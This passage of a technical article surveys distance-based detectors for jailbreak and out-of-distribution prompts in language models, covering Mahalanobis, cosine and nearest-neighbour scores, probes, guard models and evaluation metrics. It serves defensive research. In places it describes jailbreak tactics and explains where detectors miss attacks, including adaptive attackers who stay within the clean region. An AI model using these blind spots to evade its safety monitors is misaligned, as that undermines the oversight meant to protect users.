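# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution prompts by distance in a language model's representation space

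## How a prompt becomes a point, and what its distance can reveal

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns every prompt into long lists of numbers before it starts to reply. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Prompts with similar content tend to have points near one another. One family of detectors stores the points of many known clean prompts, computes the point of each new prompt, and flags the prompt if its point is far from the stored ones or in a region with few of them. Some variants also store the points of known harmful prompts and compare the new point's distance from the clean set with its distance from the harmful set.

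Developers want such detectors mainly because of adversarial inputs, which are built to make a model misclassify or misbehave. On a chat model the usual kind is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get output that the model's safety training should make it refuse. Its author may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a rare language or append a string of odd characters. The detectors came from work on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the data a system was built on. They appeal to defenders because they don't require a catalogue of attacks. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector that describes safe use well and treats any large deviation from it as a potential threat should catch even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

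### From tokens to one vector

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

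$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from position $i$ and the positions before it, with weights that depend on the text. The term $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small network that works on position $i$ alone. Information therefore moves only forward through the prompt. For example, the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" only if "river" came earlier.

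A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A model with 28 layers computes 1,400 of them for a 50-token prompt. Most detectors need to represent each prompt as a single point, a vector whose length doesn't depend on the prompt's, so they have to select or combine hidden states. Tang and Yang (2024) describe the common ways to do this in *Pooling And Attention*. One is to take the hidden state of the last token, $h_n^{L}$, because only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Another is to average over all positions, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{L}$. *NV-Embed* (2024), a paper on text embeddings, points out that averaging may dilute a key phrase. The last token's hidden state, however, may depend too heavily on how the text ends.

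An operator who rents a chat model and cannot see its hidden states can still send the text to a separate embedding model, which produces one vector per text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, built theirs from an ordinary language model. They append an end-of-text token, take the last layer's hidden state there (1,024 numbers in the smallest version), and train the model so that a query's vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a relevant document and away from those of irrelevant ones. Closeness in this space therefore means relevance, and the model was not trained to separate dangerous requests from safe ones.

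Here, *representation* means a hidden state of the protected model, a vector built from several of its hidden states, or the output of a separate embedding model.

### Reference set, score, threshold

The stored representations of known clean prompts form the *reference set*, $R$. Ganguly and colleagues fill theirs with about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions. A scoring rule $s(x;R)$ then turns the representation of a new prompt $x$ into one number, with higher values meaning more suspicious. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the remaining steps compactly. Take a further set $C$ of clean prompts, the calibration set, score each of them, and put the threshold at

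$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{\,s(x;R) : x \in C\,\}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of clean prompts that the operator is willing to flag and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the matching quantile. With 1,000 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is a score that ten of them exceed. The detector flags $x$ when $s(x;R) > \tau_\alpha$. A different $C$ moves only the threshold, and the threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only as long as real traffic resembles $C$. A different $R$ can move every score.

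Detectors differ almost entirely in $s$. A *one-class score* needs only clean prompts. A *contrastive score*, or distance margin, is the distance to the clean clusters minus the distance to known harmful clusters, so it also needs harmful examples.

### Three ways to grade a detector

Suppose a test has 1,000 clean prompts and 100 jailbreaks. Of the clean prompts, 980 score below every jailbreak. The other 20 are odd (a pasted error log, a nonsense poem) and score above every jailbreak.

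The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Here the AUROC is 0.98. *FPR@95* is the share of clean prompts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. Here it is 2%. *Recall at 1% FPR* is the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches when it flags 1% of the clean ones. Here it is zero, even though the other two results look good. The 1% limit allows only ten false alarms, and twenty odd but clean prompts score higher than every harmful one.

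A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK, which tracks how benign and malicious examples rank among a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer. On Llama-2, an open chat model from Meta, its AUROC for one family of suffix attacks was 0.942. It caught 11.4% of those attacks when its threshold flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when the threshold flagged 7.6%. On the newer Llama-3, MTK's average AUROC over twelve attack families was 0.962, but it caught an average of only 17.4% of attacks when false positives were limited to 1% of harmless prompts.

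AUROC hides this because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) raised the same objection in a different security problem, telling whether an example was in a model's training data, and argued for reporting the detection rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. Even a 1% false-positive rate is fairly high for a prompt detector, because most alarms at that rate will be false where attacks are rare.

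### Distance scores, probes and guard models

A *probe* is a small classifier that also works on hidden states, but it learns a boundary from labelled harmful and clean prompts instead of measuring a distance. In the simplest case its output is $w \cdot h + b$, with one learned weight per dimension plus a constant. Tehabsim and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using the same 1,600 prompts, half benign and half malicious, as MTK's stored examples and as the probe's training data. On Llama-2, the probe did better, with 36.3% recall at the 1% budget against MTK's 12.5%. On Vicuna, another open model, MTK did better, with 36.9% against the probe's 18.8%.

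A probe differs geometrically from a distance measure because it responds only to movement along the directions its weights pick out. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last-token hidden states of three chat models, using plain harmful and benign prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 95.0% of plain harmful requests but only 72.2% of the same requests in jailbreak templates. Doda then computed the average direction from clean prompts to the missed jailbreaks. Across the three models, only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in directions that affect the probe's output. A distance that counts every direction could in principle detect the rest of the difference, but it would also count the many directions unrelated to harm.

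Some of the misses were related to token position. In 87 of the missed Llama prompts, Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template, and in all 87 the probe fired on the tokens of that request, but the signal was gone by the last token. A distance score that measures only the last token could lose the signal in the same way. Taking the highest probe score over all tokens did not solve the problem, because it flagged every jailbreak but also every prompt in a set of harmless questions on sensitive topics.

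A *guard model* is larger, usually a whole language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to say whether a prompt or conversation is unsafe. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one on 86,759 items. A guard model learns about harm largely from those labels, so it can do badly on kinds of harm that they leave out. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained one on deliberately narrow data. At 1% FPR it caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but an average of only 31.3% across seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. A one-class distance score has the opposite weakness, because it is computed without any information about harm.

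### Unfamiliar, adversarial, harmful, likely to fail

Work on these detectors often merges four properties. Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, put everything outside safe use into a single "harmful" distribution that covers "adversarial prompts, toxic content, or off-topic queries". But an off-topic query harms nobody, so an alarm from such a detector doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt is harmful.

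A prompt is *unfamiliar* when it is unlike the prompts behind the reference set, so the same prompt can be unfamiliar to one detector and routine to another. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly leaves the definition of the distribution to the application. A question in Swahili about how long to boil rice is unfamiliar to a detector with an English reference set, but has none of the other properties if the model handles Swahili decently. Feng and colleagues tested this case on 500 benign conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their guard model flagged none of them. After they added a Mahalanobis distance (distance to a cluster's mean, in units of the cluster's own spread in each direction), the combination flagged 98.4%.

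Whether a prompt is *adversarial* depends on what someone built it to do. For example, someone might replace "dull" with "tedious" in a film review to make a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative mislabel it. If the program still labels the review correctly, the review is adversarial even though it is harmless, reads like any other review, and did not make the model fail. A prompt can also use jailbreak techniques without asking for anything harmful. The training data of Rao and colleagues include 11,411 stand-alone prompts of this kind, which they made by rewriting harmless requests with tactics from real chat logs.

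A prompt is *harmful* if a helpful answer to it would do harm in the world. "Write a text to my grandmother that pretends to come from her bank and asks for her PIN" is harmful, but it doesn't try to trick the model, and a well-trained model refuses it, so there is no failure. Its wording resembles thousands of innocent requests for help with a message, so its representation may well lie among theirs, depending on how strongly the representation encodes the fraud. This is about as close as one can get to a prompt that is only harmful. Harmless prompts that look harmful are easier to find. "How to kill a Python process?", an example from Rao and colleagues, contains a violent verb but is a routine question about stopping a program.

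A prompt may also be *likely to make the model fail*. A request to multiply 48,317 by 90,266 is innocent and ordinary, but a small model without a calculator will often get it wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguished novel inputs from those that cause errors in image classifiers, and argued that a monitor should catch the errors, whether or not the input is novel. When they doubled the brightness of test photographs, their network still classified 80.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.7% of the originals. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would therefore mostly discard correct answers.

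Of the four, distance directly reflects only unfamiliarity, and only to the extent that the representation captures it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their vectors overlapped even though dogs were new to it.

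### The assumption that attacks leave the usual region

Detecting attacks by distance works only if attacks fall outside the region that clean prompts occupy. Ganguly and colleagues treat this as true by definition, writing that adversarial prompts "must deviate" from the regularities of typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is easy to believe of a suffix of jumbled characters, but far from obvious for a fluent and polite cover story. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs inputs to pass it, also has every reason to stay inside the region. The assumption is empirical and may hold for one attack, model or layer but fail for another.

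Ganguly and colleagues first offer as evidence a map of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, on which most of the toxic texts fall outside a boundary that encloses 95% of the safe ones. But toxic text differs from everyday instructions in subject and tone, so the map is better evidence about harmful content than about attacks. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, plots actual jailbreaks using the internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack families scatter over several regions and overlap with benign inputs, and no single region held all the attacks, whichever of four benign comparison sets was used. The plots are two-dimensional projections, which distort distances, and the paper presents them only as illustrations.

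Distance may also reflect a prompt's topic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that an early-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866. This result is for a probe, but distance scores have the same problem. If a test takes its clean prompts from one collection and its attacks from another, a high AUROC may largely reflect the difference between the collections.

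## Distance to the centre of a cluster: Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis scores

The simplest distance score reduces the whole reference set to one point, its mean. If the clean prompts have representations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the mean is $\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$, and the score of a new prompt with representation $h$ is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance

$$d_E(h)=\lVert h-\mu\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\mu_j)^2}.$$

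Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors, as seen from the origin:

$$d_C(h)=1-\frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Doubling the length of $h$ doesn't change it, so it suits embedding models whose training depends on direction. It also needs very little data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that cosine distance worked with a single stored example per class, and attributes this to large language models spreading their representations fairly evenly over all directions. If a model's vectors lay in a narrow cone, every cosine distance would be small and the score would hardly distinguish between prompts.

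Neither the Euclidean nor the cosine score accounts for how the clean prompts are spread. Their hidden states may vary a lot in one direction (with prompt length, for example) and very little in another. A shift that is common among clean prompts in the first direction may never occur among them in the second, but both scores treat the two shifts the same.

### Distance in units of spread

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the clean representations. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each dimension, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of dimensions rises and falls together. The distance is

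$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances can rank the same points in opposite orders. Suppose a two-dimensional cluster has mean $(0,0)$ and uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations 3 and 0.5. The point $(3,0)$ has a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean and a Mahalanobis distance of $3/3=1$. The point $(0,1.5)$ has a Euclidean distance of 1.5 and a Mahalanobis distance of $1.5/0.5=3$. With a threshold of 2, a Euclidean detector would flag only $(3,0)$ and a Mahalanobis detector only $(0,1.5)$. Cosine distance to the mean is undefined here because a mean at the origin has no direction.

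When dimensions are correlated, the formula in effect rotates the axes first, to the directions in which the cluster varies independently (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$). If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of these and $l_i$ is how far $h$ lies from the mean along it, then

$$D^2(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Every direction adds a term to this sum, and directions with small variance get large weights. This explains most of the strengths and weaknesses of Mahalanobis distance.

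The distance also has a meaning in terms of probability. If the clean representations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in $d$ dimensions, the log of the density at $h$ is

$$\log p(h)=-\tfrac12 D^2(h)-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Only the first term depends on $h$, so ranking prompts by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) notes this when it applies the score to models that generate text. In the example, the squared distances are 1 for $(3,0)$ and 9 for $(0,1.5)$, so the density at $(3,0)$ is $e^{4}$, or about 55, times the density at $(0,1.5)$. If the clean representations are not Gaussian, the distance can still be computed, but it no longer measures how improbable a prompt is.

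### Clean points lie in a shell

In thousands of dimensions, practically no clean prompts have a Mahalanobis distance close to zero, though in two dimensions some do. For a clean point from a Gaussian, each of the $d$ terms in the sum averages 1, so the squared distance averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If they were Gaussian, the squared distance of a clean prompt would be about 4,096, give or take 91, and the distance itself about 64, give or take 0.7. Hardly any clean prompt would come closer than 60. The density is still highest at the mean, but the region near the mean has so little volume that almost all clean points lie in a thin shell farther out.

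A useful threshold therefore lies just outside the shell, and in this example an ordinary prompt may score 64 and a suspicious one 67. This threshold doesn't flag vectors very near the mean. They are as odd as vectors far outside the shell, since no clean prompt produces them, but they get the best possible scores.

The lengths of real representations can vary more than a Gaussian model predicts. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, proved a bound on how much the length of a Gaussian vector can vary around $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances, and then examined the lengths of the vectors that image classifiers produce. In SwinV2, the network they examined most closely, lengths varied far more than in samples from the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes of images. Mahalanobis distance rose with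 length for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so unfamiliar images with short vectors passed as familiar. Plain black and other single-colour images are a typical case, because they activate the network only weakly.

Their remedy is to divide every vector by its own length before computing means, covariance and distances. Across 44 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. SwinV2 had failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, and after the change it failed none. Three of the 44 classifiers gained nothing, and two of those already had well-behaved lengths. The gain may not carry over to the hidden states of a chat model, since these are all image models. The check for whether lengths are well-behaved can still be used on a chat model and takes little compute. It compares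 the lengths of samples drawn from the fitted Gaussian with those of real clean prompts.

### Several clusters and several layers

Clean data often fall into groups, and a distance to the overall mean then makes little sense. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the version on which many later detectors build. They started from an image classifier that had finished its training and took its representations $h_i$ of the training examples, which come with class labels $y_i$. They computed one mean per class and a single covariance for all classes:

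$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$ and $N$ the total. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean,

$$s(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Sharing $\Sigma$ pools the data of all classes, at the price of assuming that every class has the same shape.

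Lee and colleagues expected Gaussian classes partly for an algebraic reason. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its last layer. Gaussian classes are therefore compatible with such a classifier, but training doesn't necessarily produce them, and the lengths that Müller and Hein measured are evidence that it often doesn't. As empirical support, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

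They then repeated the computation at several layers and added up the scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell$, with one weight $\alpha_\ell$ per layer. In one test the familiar inputs were CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of house numbers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar images, the score from the last layer alone caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Combining layers raised this to 91.5%. A further step, which nudges the pixels of each test image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, brought it to 96.4%. (Text has no pixels to nudge, so this step doesn't transfer directly.)

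The distances need no attack data, but Lee and colleagues used some to get their best results. They fitted the layer weights by logistic regression on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the combined score is no longer a pure one-class score. When they tuned the detector on adversarial images, it caught 75.8% of the house numbers, compared with 96.4% when they tuned it on house numbers. Detection also got worse when they fitted the weights on a different attack from the one they tested. For DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, the AUROC was 0.916 with weights fitted on DeepFool images and 0.781 with weights fitted on a simpler attack. On another attack the drop was smaller, from 0.958 to 0.939.

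*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this method to a guard model. The two classes are the safe and unsafe prompts in the guard's training data, and each prompt is represented by an average over its tokens at the second-to-last layer. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both class means. It doesn't flag an ordinary harmful request, which lies near the unsafe mean, because the guard has already learned to handle such requests. A large distance means only that the prompt is unlike the guard's training data, so the guard's verdict on it is less trustworthy.

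### Subtracting what all inputs share

Without class labels, one can still fit a single Gaussian to the whole reference set, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. This gives the marginal Mahalanobis distance, $D_0$. Prompt detectors usually use this version because collections of clean prompts rarely have class labels. It can work well on inputs that are very different from the reference data but badly on inputs close to them. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the reference data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data. The marginal distance had an AUROC of 0.529, barely above chance, compared with 0.749 for the class-based distance of Lee and colleagues.

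Uninformative directions make even the class-based distance less effective. In this test, the unfamiliar images stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed about the same amount for familiar and unfamiliar images, but together they made up a large part of the sum and obscured the difference.

Ren and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Along the first dimension, two familiar classes have means of $-1$ and $+1$, and the unfamiliar points centre on $-3$ and $+3$. All points have the same distribution in the other dimensions. An unfamiliar point is typically 2 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the nearest class mean along the first dimension, which adds 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's squared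 distance, with a standard deviation of 45. A random unfamiliar point's squared distance therefore exceeds a random familiar point's by 64 on average, with a standard deviation of about 66, so the unfamiliar point has the larger distance about 83% of the time. The simulation gave an AUROC of 0.831, although the first dimension alone separates the groups perfectly.

Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the marginal distance from the class distance:

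$$s_{\mathrm{rel}}(h)=\min_k\big[D_k^2(h)-D_0^2(h)\big].$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how much worse the input fits its nearest class than it fits the data as a whole, which amounts to a likelihood ratio. In a direction where all classes share the same mean and spread, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so their terms cancel, including any random noise. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation and to 0.810 on the photographs.

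On text, the gain from the relative distance depended on whether the model had been fine-tuned. CLINC150 is a collection of requests to a digital assistant, with 150 kinds of intent plus some requests that fit none of them. On representations from BERT, an early transformer, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the intents, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative one 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. On bacterial DNA sequences, however, the relative distance was still clearly better after fine-tuning, at 0.720 against 0.559. A chat model is probably closer to BERT before fine-tuning, since nobody trained it to sort clean prompts into the detector's classes. It therefore probably keeps more of the uninformative directions whose effect the relative distance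 subtracts.

Prompts without labels form a single class, so $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the same distance and the relative score is always zero. The background then has to come from other data, such as a broader collection of text. Subtracting the distance to a cluster of harmful prompts, instead of the background distance, would give a contrastive score.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With $n$ reference points, the points vary in at most $n-1$ directions, and the estimated variance in all the others is zero. If $n-1$ is below the number of dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, skips the directions with zero variance, so a prompt can lie any distance along them without affecting its score. With somewhat more points than dimensions, $\Sigma$ is invertible but still inaccurate. The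 smallest variances tend to be too small, and because the formula divides by them, slight errors in their values cause large errors in the distance.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated this problem. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with 768-dimensional representations, on five examples for each of 12 intents. A covariance estimated from those 60 points covers at most 59 of the 768 directions, and using it gave an AUROC of 0.850. They then kept the model fixed and re-estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples. This raised the AUROC to 0.989, which shows that the covariance estimate had limited detection, not the representations. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 points.

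When more data are not available, the standard response is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a round one of the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. In the two-dimensional example the average variance is 4.625. With $\alpha=0.1$ the variances 9 and 0.25 become 8.56 and 0.69, and the distances of $(3,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$ change from 1 and 3 to 1.03 and 1.81. Above $\alpha\approx0.37$, $(3,0)$ is the farther point, as it is under Euclidean distance. Increasing $\alpha$ moves the score from Mahalanobis distance towards Euclidean distance, which it equals up to a constant factor at $\alpha=1$. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) gave a formula for estimating from the data the $\alpha$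 that minimises the expected squared error between $\Sigma_\alpha$ and the true covariance.

A cruder option keeps only the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$, which leaves one variance per dimension to estimate but ignores all correlations. Talur and colleagues compared the options on requests to digital assistants, again with five examples per intent. The table gives the AUROC for each option, with $\alpha=0.1$ for the fixed shrinkage.

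| Dataset | Points for the covariance | No correction | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Corrections helped more when there were fewer points, and the choice of correction made little difference. With ten examples per intent on CLINC150 (1,500 points), the uncorrected covariance performed as well as shrinkage, and the diagonal covariance was slightly worse than both. Detectors for chat models still use corrections. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak defence, projects hidden states onto a smaller number of principal directions and then applies shrinkage. Another estimator, the Minimum Covariance Determinant, is designed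 for reference sets that contain outliers.

The Mahalanobis score has another problem that more data can't fix. If harmful prompts differ from clean ones mainly along a direction in which clean prompts already vary a lot, dividing by that large variance reduces the difference between them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) argues that this limits how much shrinkage can help. In 19 tests on images, documents and text, a linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The representations contained the information needed to separate the two groups, even though the unfamiliar examples were not unusually far away.

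### Early results on unfamiliar requests

Much of the case for using Mahalanobis distance on text comes from *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, by Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021). They wanted an assistant to recognise requests it was not designed to handle. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the known intents of CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, computed class means and a shared covariance as Lee and colleagues had done, and compared Mahalanobis distance with a baseline that flags a request when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

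| Dataset | AUROC, class probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR@95, class probability | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 25.5% | 12.3% |

The AUROC changed little, but false alarms fell by about half or more. FPR@95 here is the share of known requests flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown ones. The SNIPS figures varied widely depending on which intents Podolskiy and colleagues held out. Euclidean distance did far worse than any version of Mahalanobis distance. The representation also mattered. On SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance on an older convolutional network reached only 0.871, which was lower than the score from that network's own class probabilities.

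They also examined why the distance worked. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the 150 class means of CLINC150 were nearly at right angles and had almost equal lengths. Individual requests were close to the mean of their class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Known requests therefore varied mainly along roughly 150 of the available directions. Unknown requests differed from them in the other directions, where known requests hardly vary and even a modest deviation greatly increases the distance. RoBERTa without fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

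Ren and colleagues found nearly the reverse on photographs, where the useful signal was in the directions of large variance. The two results are compatible if some unfamiliar inputs leave the subspace that familiar inputs occupy, while others stay within it but fall between the known classes. Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to the first kind and much worse at detecting the second. This would also explain why the marginal distance did about as well as the class-based one in Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments but so badly on CIFAR-100.

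Podolskiy and colleagues reported that their detector's main weakness was unknown requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message", which the assistant could not do. None of the unknown requests was an attack, and detection is much easier with a fine-tuned classifier that has tidy clusters than in open-ended chat.

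### One Gaussian over several clusters

A model that generates text has no intent classes to define the clusters. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian then fits badly, because the representations form several clusters. For example, suppose that in one dimension half the clean points lie around $-5$ and half around $+5$, each group with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. A new point at 0 gets a distance of 0, the lowest possible, although it lies 5 within-cluster standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

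Their direct evidence is a pair of two-dimensional plots of representations from translation models, in which the points visibly form more than one group. Their benchmark gives a better idea of how much assuming a single Gaussian hurts detection. It compares a single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance with scores based on the model's next-word probabilities. Mahalanobis distance did worse in all three tests, but sometimes only slightly. For translation models given medical or parliamentary text instead of everyday sentences, it had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.86 for the best alternative. For a dialogue model given unfamiliar kinds of conversation, the figures were 0.84 and 0.86. The third test used BLOOMZ, a multilingual model instructed to translate, and measured how well each score separated known languages from German, which was not among the model's intended training languages. There the figures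 were 0.66 and 0.71.

Filtering by Mahalanobis distance did not reliably improve the translations either, because the model had translated many of the unfamiliar sentences well. In the tests with medical and parliamentary text, the filter removed 36.5% of all sentences, and the average BLEU score of the remaining translations, which measures overlap with human translations, fell slightly from 46.2 to 45.4.

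A broad Gaussian also accepts whatever its reference set contains. Balachandran tested this with a document classifier and memos that the detector was supposed to flag. When the training and reference documents included memos, Mahalanobis distance separated memos from other documents with an AUROC of 0.555. The AUROC rose to 0.937 after Balachandran removed the memos from both sets and retrained the classifier. A detector whose reference set comes from unfiltered chat logs could miss jailbreaks for the same reason.

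The obvious fix is to fit several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance, but this leaves fewer points for estimating each covariance and requires choosing the number of clusters. Müller and Hein note that such mixtures have worked in small experiments with modified training, but that attempts to add them to existing classifiers with 1,000 image classes have so far failed.

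## Nearest neighbours, local density and data depth

A detector can cope with several clusters without finding or counting them. It keeps every reference vector and measures how far a new prompt lies from the closest ones. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance to the $k$-th closest,

$$s_k(h)=\lVert h-h_{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $h_{(1)},h_{(2)},\dots$ are the reference vectors in order of their distance from $h$. Some versions average the first $k$ distances instead.

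Suppose six clean prompts lie at $-6,-5,-4,4,5$ and $6$ in one dimension, and $k=2$. A new prompt at 0 is 4 away from both of its nearest neighbours, so it scores 4. A new prompt at 5.5 scores 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to the same six points reverses this ranking, because the prompt at 0 is at the mean and the prompt at 5.5 is 1.1 standard deviations from it.

A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to jailbreaks left in the reference set by mistake. With $k=1$, one such jailbreak is enough to give every similar jailbreak a low score, while with $k=10$ it takes ten. But if $k$ is larger than the number of stored prompts on some legitimate topic, new prompts on that topic look isolated and score high.

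Neighbour distances also lose contrast in high dimensions. In *Forte*, a paper on unfamiliar images, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect for clean vectors from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The squared distance between two such vectors has a mean of $2\sigma^2 d$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{8d}$. For $d=1{,}024$ and $\sigma=1$, these are 2,048 and about 91. If a new point comes from a cluster whose centre is $\Delta$ away, the mean rises by $\Delta^2$, so even a shift of $8\sigma$ adds only 64, which is less than one standard deviation of the squared distance. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with Mahalanobis distance, and switching to neighbour distances doesn't remove it. kNN works in practice to the extent that real representations vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

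### Local outlier factor

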